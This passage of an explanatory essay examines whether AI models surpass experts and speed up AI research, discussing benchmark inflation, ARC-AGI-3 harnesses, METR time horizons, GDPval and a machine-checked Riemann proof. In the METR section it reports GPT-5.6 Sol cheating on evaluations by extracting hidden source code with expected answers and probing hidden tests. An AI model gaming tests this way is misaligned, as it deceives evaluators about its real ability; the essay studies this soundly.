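Astra illustrates the first premise. The Stanford researchers Reuel and Hardy accuse OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with slightly different instructions, software or computing power to get the highest score. According to Live Science, a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists listed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6%, and the published page listed it as 99.9%. Artificial Analysis found no improvement over the previous model on its general index, and Astra dropped in the rankings on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations.

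The best reply is that if companies inflate every model's score by the same amount, each score is too high but the difference between old and new models is real. Inflation may well have grown, though, because companies can train models most directly for tasks that are easy to check, and METR's index consists of such tasks. METR acknowledges that the index could therefore overstate the real improvement, Infobae reports. Inflated scores are a strong objection to the claim that models have general expertise, but a weak one to the claim that they beat experts at some tasks, since a valid new proof doesn't depend on how anyone ran a test.

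Few people dispute the second premise, and METR accepts it for Anthropic's polls. But in those polls, employees reported about twice as large a gain with the newest internal model as they had with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. If they exaggerated by the same factor both times, the true gain also doubled, however small it was. This argument fails if employees became more enthusiastic as the models improved, and informal polls can't rule that out. METR considers its interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling of the company's pace, but it does not base its estimate on them alone.

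On the third premise, Anthropic states in *When AI builds itself*, for example, that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This doesn't show that the company makes progress eight times as fast, because the extra code may be trivial or badly written, and someone has to maintain it. Narayanan makes the broader point that individual scientists have become more productive for decades, while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. AI could make this worse if researchers who consult the same few models end up with similar ideas.

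In a July 2026 post, Thomas Kwa of METR argues that under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies a smaller productivity gain, with coding agents making an individual Anthropic researcher more than twice as productive. This is a good answer to anyone who says the code figure shows nothing. It doesn't answer Narayanan's point, because it concerns individual productivity, and the company's progress may still depend on decisions that AI doesn't speed up.

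The fourth premise is the hardest to dismiss, because AI progress has sped up before for reasons that had little to do with AI doing the research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability. It attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This shows that a single good idea can speed up progress. METR's comparison may also exaggerate the change if progress was unusually slow from 2023 to 2025.

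Some sceptics say money is another possible cause of the speed-up, because Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR ruled out only the computing power used for training, but companies also use chips to run small experiments and the agents that assist researchers. More spending on agents would support the claim that AI causes the speed-up, but would also mean the speed-up is expensive to maintain.

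Rodriguez gives the best reply to the other alternatives. She argues that a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted so long. This is persuasive against any single event, which would normally produce a jump and then a return to the old pace, but less so against several events in a row. Anthropic could have hired steadily all year, or its researchers could have had two or three good ideas, and one year of data is too little to rule this out. The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report wouldn't necessarily settle the question, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

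### False or merely unproven

The sceptical argument concludes that the claims are unproven, but people sometimes repeat it as if it showed that the claims are false. Showing that a claim is false takes evidence that would be unlikely if the claim were true, and a small test seldom provides such evidence.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's experiment, experts rejected both of the AI-written papers. If agents could produce an acceptable research paper half the time, two rejections would still happen in one experiment out of four. If they succeeded nine times out of ten, it would happen in only one out of a hundred. The result is therefore strong evidence that agents of the kind tested are not highly reliable, but weak evidence against their succeeding fairly often. Narayanan and Kapoor call their findings tentative, and acknowledge that their known scepticism could have influenced the work and that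 the experts knew an AI had written the papers.

The claim that AI already builds its successors without people is false by Anthropic's own account. AI has not been shown to surpass experts in general, and Astra's weak results on ordinary office work are evidence against it. Anthropic is probably making faster progress, at least on tasks that are easy to check. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how it analyses the data. Even the lowest estimate is a speedup, though hardly a dramatic one. It is much less certain that AI caused most of the change.

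How much proof people need also depends on what they are deciding. Anthropic's policy calls for extra safeguards when its specialists observe or merely anticipate a doubling of the pace. Someone could therefore accept every sceptical premise and still think the company was right to treat the threshold as reached.

### Where the three views part

Supporters, sceptics and people with an intermediate view accept many of the same reported facts. They disagree mainly about six questions, and people within each group don't always give the same answers.

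| Question | Both claims are already true | The claims are partly true | The claims are not yet shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do high test scores show expertise? | Yes, and speed and breadth add to it | Only for the kinds of task tested | Not without tests on untidy, unfamiliar work |
| Do models do expert work? | Yes, in most work done on a computer | In some work, with people checking it | Not reliably enough |
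| Can models do research? | Largely, because most research is engineering | They assist, while people direct and judge | Only where results are easy to check |
| Does an individual's extra speed make research faster? | Yes, to a large extent | Partly, because some steps still wait for people | It may not, because other bottlenecks remain |
| Did AI cause the faster progress? | Yes, mostly | Probably most of it at Anthropic, with great uncertainty | Nobody has ruled out the other causes |
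| Does the process feed itself? | It has started to | It could, but it still depends on people | There is no good evidence yet, and diminishing returns may prevent it |

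## Do test scores above the human baseline show expertise?

A human baseline is the score a particular group of people reached on a test under particular conditions. A model that beats it has outperformed those people on those tasks. Whether this shows expertise depends on who the people were, what help they had, and how closely the tasks resemble an expert's work.

### How testers make a human baseline

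Human baselines often come from people who are not specialists, so a model could beat them without matching an expert at anything. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on how models reason in visual games, describes three examples. The baseline for AI GameStore comes from 106 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, who had two minutes per game. For Baby Vision, which includes mazes and line-tracing puzzles, 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree answered all 388 questions. For ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games on which Astra did so well, the ARC Prize Foundation tested members of the public.

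A two-minute limit gives people very little time to learn an unfamiliar game, which lowers the human score. A model then looks better than it would against people who had up to half an hour, as ARC Prize's testers did. Practice raises the human score, because people usually play better the second time, so ARC Prize counts only a person's first run. It also decided not to base its scoring on games from its public website, where people may have practised anonymously before logging in.

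Pay affects how hard people try. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, reports that a few testers rushed through the games and abandoned hard ones to look for easier ones, apparently because they had misunderstood the incentive. The organisers excluded those sessions. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is to measure what people can do when they try, but comparable attempts by a model still count.

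Researchers have proposed rules for reporting human baselines. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for benchmarks, gives full marks for the human score only if the benchmark's makers explain how they obtained it. They should also state whether the participants were average people or experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, requires reports to give the number of participants and any important differences between the human and AI tests. These rules help readers interpret a score, but a baseline from amateurs isn't evidence of how experts would perform, even if it is carefully documented.

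### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games and keeps the other 110 private to make it harder for developers to train models on them.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each game, usually out of about ten who tried. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten people who tried one public game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

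A model's score is not the share of games it finishes. It depends on how many moves the model needs compared with people. With h for the human baseline and a for the model's number of moves, each completed level earns:

level score = (h / a)²

If the baseline for a level is 10 moves and a model needs 20, the model earns 25% for that level. ARC Prize caps each level's score slightly above 100%, gives later levels more weight, and averages over all the games. A model could therefore total 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more moves than the baseline, or by playing many levels perfectly and never finishing others.

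The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among only the people who completed it, so on a hard level the model is compared with a successful minority. A score of 100% is therefore much higher than the average tester's score, which OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates was 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize originally compared models with the second-best player. It switched to the median player because a lucky choice early in a level could produce an unusually low number of moves. The change can make a large difference on a single level. Suppose that five people finish a level in 20, 25, 40, 50 and 60 moves, and a model needs 40. The model scores 39% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. ARC Prize put the net effect on scores at only about half a percentage point.

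Astra's two headline scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed older material when the record grew too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The table shows some of these results, with the cost of each run rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

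| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

Keeping the earlier reasoning made far more difference to Astra's score than reasoning longer. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum effort.

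OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out the game again on every move. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI wants its models to score well, but it uses the new settings in its own products, and they contain no hints about the games.

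Other harnesses do contain such help. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one built by researchers at Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that scores obtained with such a harness partly measure the ingenuity of the people who built it.

The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because they all play under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since people don't forget their plans after every move. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness. That is a reasonable demand of an AGI, but the human testers didn't have to meet it. The finding that Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels comes from the Provider Adapter.

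Many reports mixed scores from the two harnesses. TNW admits that its own coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large rise.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own programs, and it built maze solvers and other tools for individual games. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so these results don't show how Astra compares with people who have the same tools.

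People were also much cheaper than Astra. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. At their success rate on the public games, that comes to about $35 per finished game, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Success at closed games can't show that ability, so ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI. But the result did show that the foundation was wrong to expect models to need many more moves than people even when they could finish a game.

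The designers deliberately left out language and specialist knowledge, and every tester was seeing the games for the first time. Astra's score is therefore good evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, but almost no evidence of expertise.

### What a nearly perfect score proves

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, is closer to a test of expertise because its problems require advanced mathematics. When the tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved. OpenAI rounded the score to 98% in its launch announcement.

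The corrections can't explain most of this rise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if Tier 4 had the same share of errors, and each one had kept the best early model from being credited with a correct answer, that model's true score would have been at most 47%, less than half of Astra's. The real effect was probably much smaller, since a model that could solve so few problems is likely to have lost few correct answers to errors.

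Epoch AI now considers the tier saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. This shows that models can solve problems like these, but not that they can do the other things a mathematician does, such as deciding which problems are worth solving. The 97.6% figure is the share of problems solved, not a comparison with people.

High scores have misled people before. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks. GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than those models, but its strengths are also uneven. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that it set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering.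 Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that six models, including its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees when the organisation tried them on its own work.

### Faults that raise scores and faults that lower them

A model's score overstates its ability if it has already seen the problems, or very similar ones, during training. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a sign that this happened with two earlier ARC benchmarks, which represent colours by numbers. The prompt didn't say which number stood for which colour, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly wrote in its reasoning that green was 3 and magenta was 6. This strongly suggests that its training data contained ARC puzzles, though not that it had memorised the answers.

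Keeping the test problems secret only partly prevents models from practicing for the test. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the correct ones. The foundation believes frontier models got this kind of extensive practice on the older puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. It therefore made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones. This protects against practice on the published games, but developers could still train a model on a wide variety of invented games.

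Other faults make models look worse than they are. If the answer key is wrong, a model loses marks for a correct answer. If a tenth of the key were wrong, even a perfect mathematician would score only about 90%. The errors in FrontierMath may therefore have hidden some of the ability of later, stronger models.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, consists of 500 real software problems, with automated tests that check each solution. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training.

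The 59.4% probably overstates how common such tests are in the whole benchmark, because OpenAI examined problems that models were failing, and unfair tests cause failures. Even so, a score of 80% could come from a model that solved nearly every problem or from a weaker one that had memorized some answers. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.

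A test's format can hide ability even if its answer key has no errors. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of text games, converted five public ARC-AGI-3 games to text. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level of these versions, though it had scored only 0.4% on the private games in their original format. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the public games are easier and the text versions can't reproduce all the spatial logic. But the contrast suggests that much of the model's difficulty lay in handling pictures and space, not in discovering rules.

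Companies' comparisons with their competitors can also be uneven. OpenAI said in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had outscored Anthropic's Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113. The leaderboard had excluded the other nine because a substitute model had worked on them.

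### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR's time horizon, the task length shown in the graph that Marcus criticises, is meant to avoid saturation. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, which puts weak and strong models on the same scale.

The first step is to measure how long skilled people take for each task. Second Thoughts explains that METR combined three sets of tasks to get a wide range, from single steps that take a software developer a few seconds to research problems on which an expert might spend eight hours. Next, METR has the model attempt the tasks and records how often it succeeds. It then fits a smooth curve that falls as tasks get longer:

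success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, and k determines how steeply the success rate falls as t increases. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the success rate is 80%.

In METR's August 2025 results, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread. These two points give a k of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete about 26% of tasks that take a person eight hours, and it would reach a 95% success rate only on tasks of about four minutes. A two-hour horizon at 50% therefore doesn't mean that a model can reliably do tasks that take a person two hours.

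The estimates depend on the tasks and on the people who supplied the timings. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. GPT-5's horizon at 50% rose to 214 minutes, although the model hadn't changed. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human timings came from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. If people more familiar with the work would have taken half as long on every task, every horizon would be halved. The rate of growth would stay the same, so this criticism weakens the claim that a model can do two hours of work more than it weakens the claim that models are improving quickly.

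Witkin also argues that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR acknowledges many of the differences from real work. Unlike many expert jobs, the tasks must all be ones that a computer can mark, few involve scarce resources or severely punish a mistake, and none require working with other agents. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the graph with records of real work at OpenAI and Google and concludes that the graph greatly overstates the length of the tasks that models can handle. The comparison has the advantage of using real work, but employees choose what they give to a model, so a change in their choices could look like a change in its ability.

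The scale also works only if some tasks are still too hard for the model. METR says the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so the remaining tasks gave little evidence of where its ability ended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable.

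A different problem arose in June, when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

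METR's estimate of Sol's 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how it counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

An invented example shows why the numbers differ so much. Suppose a model solves one of the five longest tasks and cheats on the other four. Its success rate on them is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 100% if it counts as success. If METR discards the four attempts that involved cheating, the rate is also 100%, but it is based on a single task. The curve then has very little data for the longest tasks, which is why the upper limit for Sol reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

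METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is the right choice for judging whether the model will do a job as instructed, since copying an answer from a hidden file won't work when there is no such file. But it may understate what Sol could do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success may overstate Sol's ability, since it might not have been able to solve the task without cheating.

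METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

In November, METR published a newer assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

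### A test that would settle the question

An independent organisation could test whether models surpass experts in a profession by commissioning 100 new tasks from people who do that work. The tasks would include vague instructions, missing information and choices between conflicting goals as often as the real job does. The organisation would keep the tasks secret until the day of the test and never reuse them.

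Five specialists with strong records would do each task. They would have the same documents, software and reference material as the model and would earn more for better work. Another group would also have an AI assistant, so that the model could be compared with people who use AI. Before the test, the organisation would publish the model's harness, the number of attempts allowed, and the penalty for cheating.

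Other specialists would then rank the submissions without knowing who produced them. The model would win a task if its work ranked above that of the median specialist in the group working without an AI assistant. If it were as good as that specialist, it would win about 50 of the 100 tasks, though chance would typically shift that number by about 5. Luck could therefore easily explain 53 wins but would be an unlikely explanation for 65.

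The organisation would also run each task several times and publish the model's worst results as well as the average, because one disastrous error can outweigh many small improvements. The reported cost would include the time people spend checking the model's work. A model that won clearly, seldom failed badly and still cost less would have surpassed the specialists in that profession, but one that won on average and failed badly in a tenth of its attempts would still need an expert to check it.

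A large AI company can afford such a test. If each task took eight hours and specialists earned $150 an hour, the group without an AI assistant would cost $600,000, which is a lot for a university department but little for a company that trains a model on more than 100,000 chips.

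## Do models beat experts at professional work and discovery?

OpenAI already runs a simpler version of such a test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product, and its tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A model receives a full brief and returns a finished piece of work, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Professionals then compare it with a human expert's version without knowing which is which. This removes a bias that may have affected Narayanan and Kapoor's experiment, where the experts knew that an AI had written the papers.

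In October 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best models were approaching experts in quality. Two months later, OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 beat or tied professionals in 70.9% of comparisons (reported in Buntz, 2025, *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*).

The 70.9% figure is somewhat inflated because it counts ties in the model's favour. If two equally good workers tied in 20% of comparisons, each would beat or tie the other 60% of the time. A model just as good as the professionals would reach 70.9% only if the judges called about 42% of comparisons a tie. If there were fewer ties than that, GPT-5.2 won more often than it lost.

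But GDPval leaves out much of what makes professional work hard. The brief contains the information the model needs, and the model answers only once. An accountant may spend longer getting missing receipts from a client than filling in the spreadsheet, and the client may want something different after seeing the first draft. The percentage also doesn't show how bad the losing entries were, which could range from slightly dull reports to ones with invented figures.

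OpenAI also said that GPT-5.2 did the work 11 times as fast as the professionals and for less than 1% of the cost. That saving would shrink if a professional had to check the results.

OpenAI sells the models, but it also runs GDPval, its own measure of economically valuable work, and decides when to publish the results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that GDPval was missing from Astra's launch materials. In November, OpenAI reported results on a new internal version with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The gain is evidence of progress between models, but it doesn't show how either model compares with professionals.

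### Tests that use whole projects

Models do much worse when they have to complete an entire project. For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked more than 250 experts for projects they had already finished, many of which had taken days or weeks. The resulting benchmark has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields of computer-based work. An example of a suitable task is moving a running cheetah into a video of another race, which requires tracking the animal, cutting it out of every frame and matching the colours.

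The agents work on a computer with professional software installed, and programs check most of the results against the expert's own. Many tasks give no credit unless the work meets a certain condition. For instance, an agent scores zero if its instructions for a cutting machine would make the tool collide with something, even if the shape would have been accurate.

In the June 2026 results, the best system, OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-5.5, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. No system completed more than one of the 38 hardest. Only 3.8% of attempts reached the five-hour time limit, so the limit explains few of the failures.

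Sun and colleagues also examined why Anthropic's agent failed when it used Opus 4.7. In about three quarters of the failures, it had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach. They attribute this mainly to missing specialist knowledge, which led the agent to write improvised scripts instead of using the profession's own software. A model that does well on written science exams may still lack this knowledge, because models learn largely from text, and textbooks explain a field's principles better than they explain how its practitioners get a job done.

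*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, which uses about 250 projects from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The table follows Sun and colleagues' comparison of the three tests. They counted the fields in each test using their own list of 55 fields, which favours their own benchmark.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
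|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Industry professionals | Freelance projects | Projects that experts had completed |
| Length of the tasks | Hours to days | Hours to days | Hours to weeks |
| Fields covered, out of 55 | 16 | 14 | 55 |
| Who judges the work | Human experts | Human experts | Mostly programs |

Results on Agents' Last Exam are much lower than those on GDPval, probably because the tests use different standards. On GDPval, a model's work is compared with a professional's, while on Agents' Last Exam it must meet every requirement. If a model and a professional both made a serious mistake in a financial plan, the model could still win on GDPval but would fail on Agents' Last Exam. The gap can't be due to older models, because GPT-5.5, which was tested on Agents' Last Exam, is newer than GPT-5.2, which was tested on GDPval.

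By the same reasoning, a score of 24% doesn't mean that professionals are four times as good. A second expert, given the same files and checked by the same programs, might also lose marks for doing the job in a different but reasonable way. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have the advantage of human judges, who can recognise such a solution.

Longer projects also give errors more chances to accumulate, so a model could do very well on short tasks and still fail at most long ones.

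Newer models score higher on Agents' Last Exam. Business Standard reports a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher at less than a third of the cost. However, IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI's comparison uses partial credit, so a model earns points for projects it doesn't finish. If the 59.3% uses the same measure, the newer model scores about 64.5%.

Partial credit can be much higher than the completion rate. In June, Codex earned 64.7% of the available credit on the easiest group of tasks but fully completed only 38.1% of them. GPT-6.2 Astra's partial credit therefore doesn't show that it can complete two thirds of professional projects. Codex's partial credit across all three groups averaged roughly 42%, which suggests that models have improved considerably since June, although the tasks have also changed.

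### Debate champions and a hardened network

Some tests compare models with unusually strong performers. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, compared AI systems with debate champions and professional canvassers. The systems were more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real-money donations.

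Donations measure persuasion better than asking people whether an argument convinced them, because donating costs them money. Beating these opponents is also much stronger evidence than beating random members of the public would be. But donations measure only how well persuasion works. A canvasser might also raise more money by exaggerating what a charity achieves, and the charity might not want to employ them.

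AISI's Zero Energy test simulates the computer network of a company that does sensitive research, with defences designed by specialists. The model has to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, this one has no planted route to the target. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route.

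GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished (an unrelated fault cut one short), and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A human specialist who charged $100 an hour would work less than two hours for $168.

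Twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck. A model with a 78% success rate would manage this only about 5% of the time. The runs show that the model is reliable on this network, but because all 12 used the same one, they don't show that it would be equally reliable on others.

A configuration error in AISI's test also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no login credentials. The result therefore shows what the models can do once they have some network access, but not whether they could have broken in from outside.

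The simulated network also had no security team to notice an intrusion and respond, only automatic protection on its computers. This matters because a 15-hour attack would give a competent team most of a day to stop it. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off some of the network's protections because those protections didn't work well in the simulation. The network was smaller than most real ones and had no actual users.

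AISI regards the results as a minimum, since the models might do more with better software around them or a larger budget. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said it was possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could breach some British organisations on their own. Zero Energy is good evidence that models can do difficult security work that takes many hours. To show that they surpass human specialists at it, AISI would need to give a skilled human team the same starting position and amount of time.

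### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Open problems in mathematics allow a more decisive comparison. No expert has solved them, so a valid solution goes beyond what experts had achieved. The problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, by contrast, have known answers.

The most famous example came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed:

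ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

This sum defines the function when the real part of s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers. The hypothesis is that the function equals zero only when s is a negative even integer or has a real part of 1/2.

Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean, introduced in 2013, spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking by hand. The author writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. The result of the check doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof sounds or whether a person or a model wrote it.

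Unless the checking program has a bug, a successful check guarantees that the theorem, exactly as written, follows from the stated assumptions. But the theorem as written may not be the one the author meant. In Lean, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the author declares both as natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. Lean would therefore accept a proof that a − b is never negative, which is false for ordinary subtraction. An author can also add an assumption that implicitly contains the conclusion.

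Verifiers have addressed all of these possibilities for the Riemann hypothesis. More than a year before the announcement, Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so nobody had to rely on Anthropic's wording. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement. On 21 November, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib jointly certified the statement and the proof.

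Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that they also confirmed the proof uses no additional unproven assumptions. Several checking programs written by different methods accepted it, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks without finding an error. The proof could be wrong only through a very unlikely combination of faults. Alpöge says his argument also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which applies to a wider family of functions, but the joint certification covered only the classical version.

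The proof is about 17 million lines long. Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand all of it, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human fully does. According to Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that "the computer is extraordinarily picky, way pickier than I am", but that he still has to work to understand the proof himself.

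The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided by early December whether Alpöge qualifies. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. These rules apply to any solution, so the delay doesn't suggest that the institute doubts the proof.

Other results have weaker support. In September, OpenAI said its technology had been key to a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Kontorovich later spoke to a reporter as if the matter were settled, but his remark is much weaker evidence than the published checks of the Riemann proof. In October, TNW reported that OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes claim. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI said the results without them could contain errors, so the manuscripts should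 not count as 722 established discoveries.

The results also vary in importance. One concerns a region to the right of the line with real part 1/2 where the zeta function has no zeros, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would make any such result redundant. People still have to judge whether a theorem was worth proving, because Lean can confirm only that it is correct.

Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean, so people must check the results in other ways. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects, mostly in biology, in which agents updated or rewrote scientists' software. One agent combined 15 quality-control programs into one, which cut the running time on a large dataset from more than 15 hours to about 15 minutes. In another project, an agent accidentally inverted an important setting in a statistical method, and some of its errors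 were hard to spot from the output. Researchers found one bug only by running the program on thousands of artificial datasets with known correct results.

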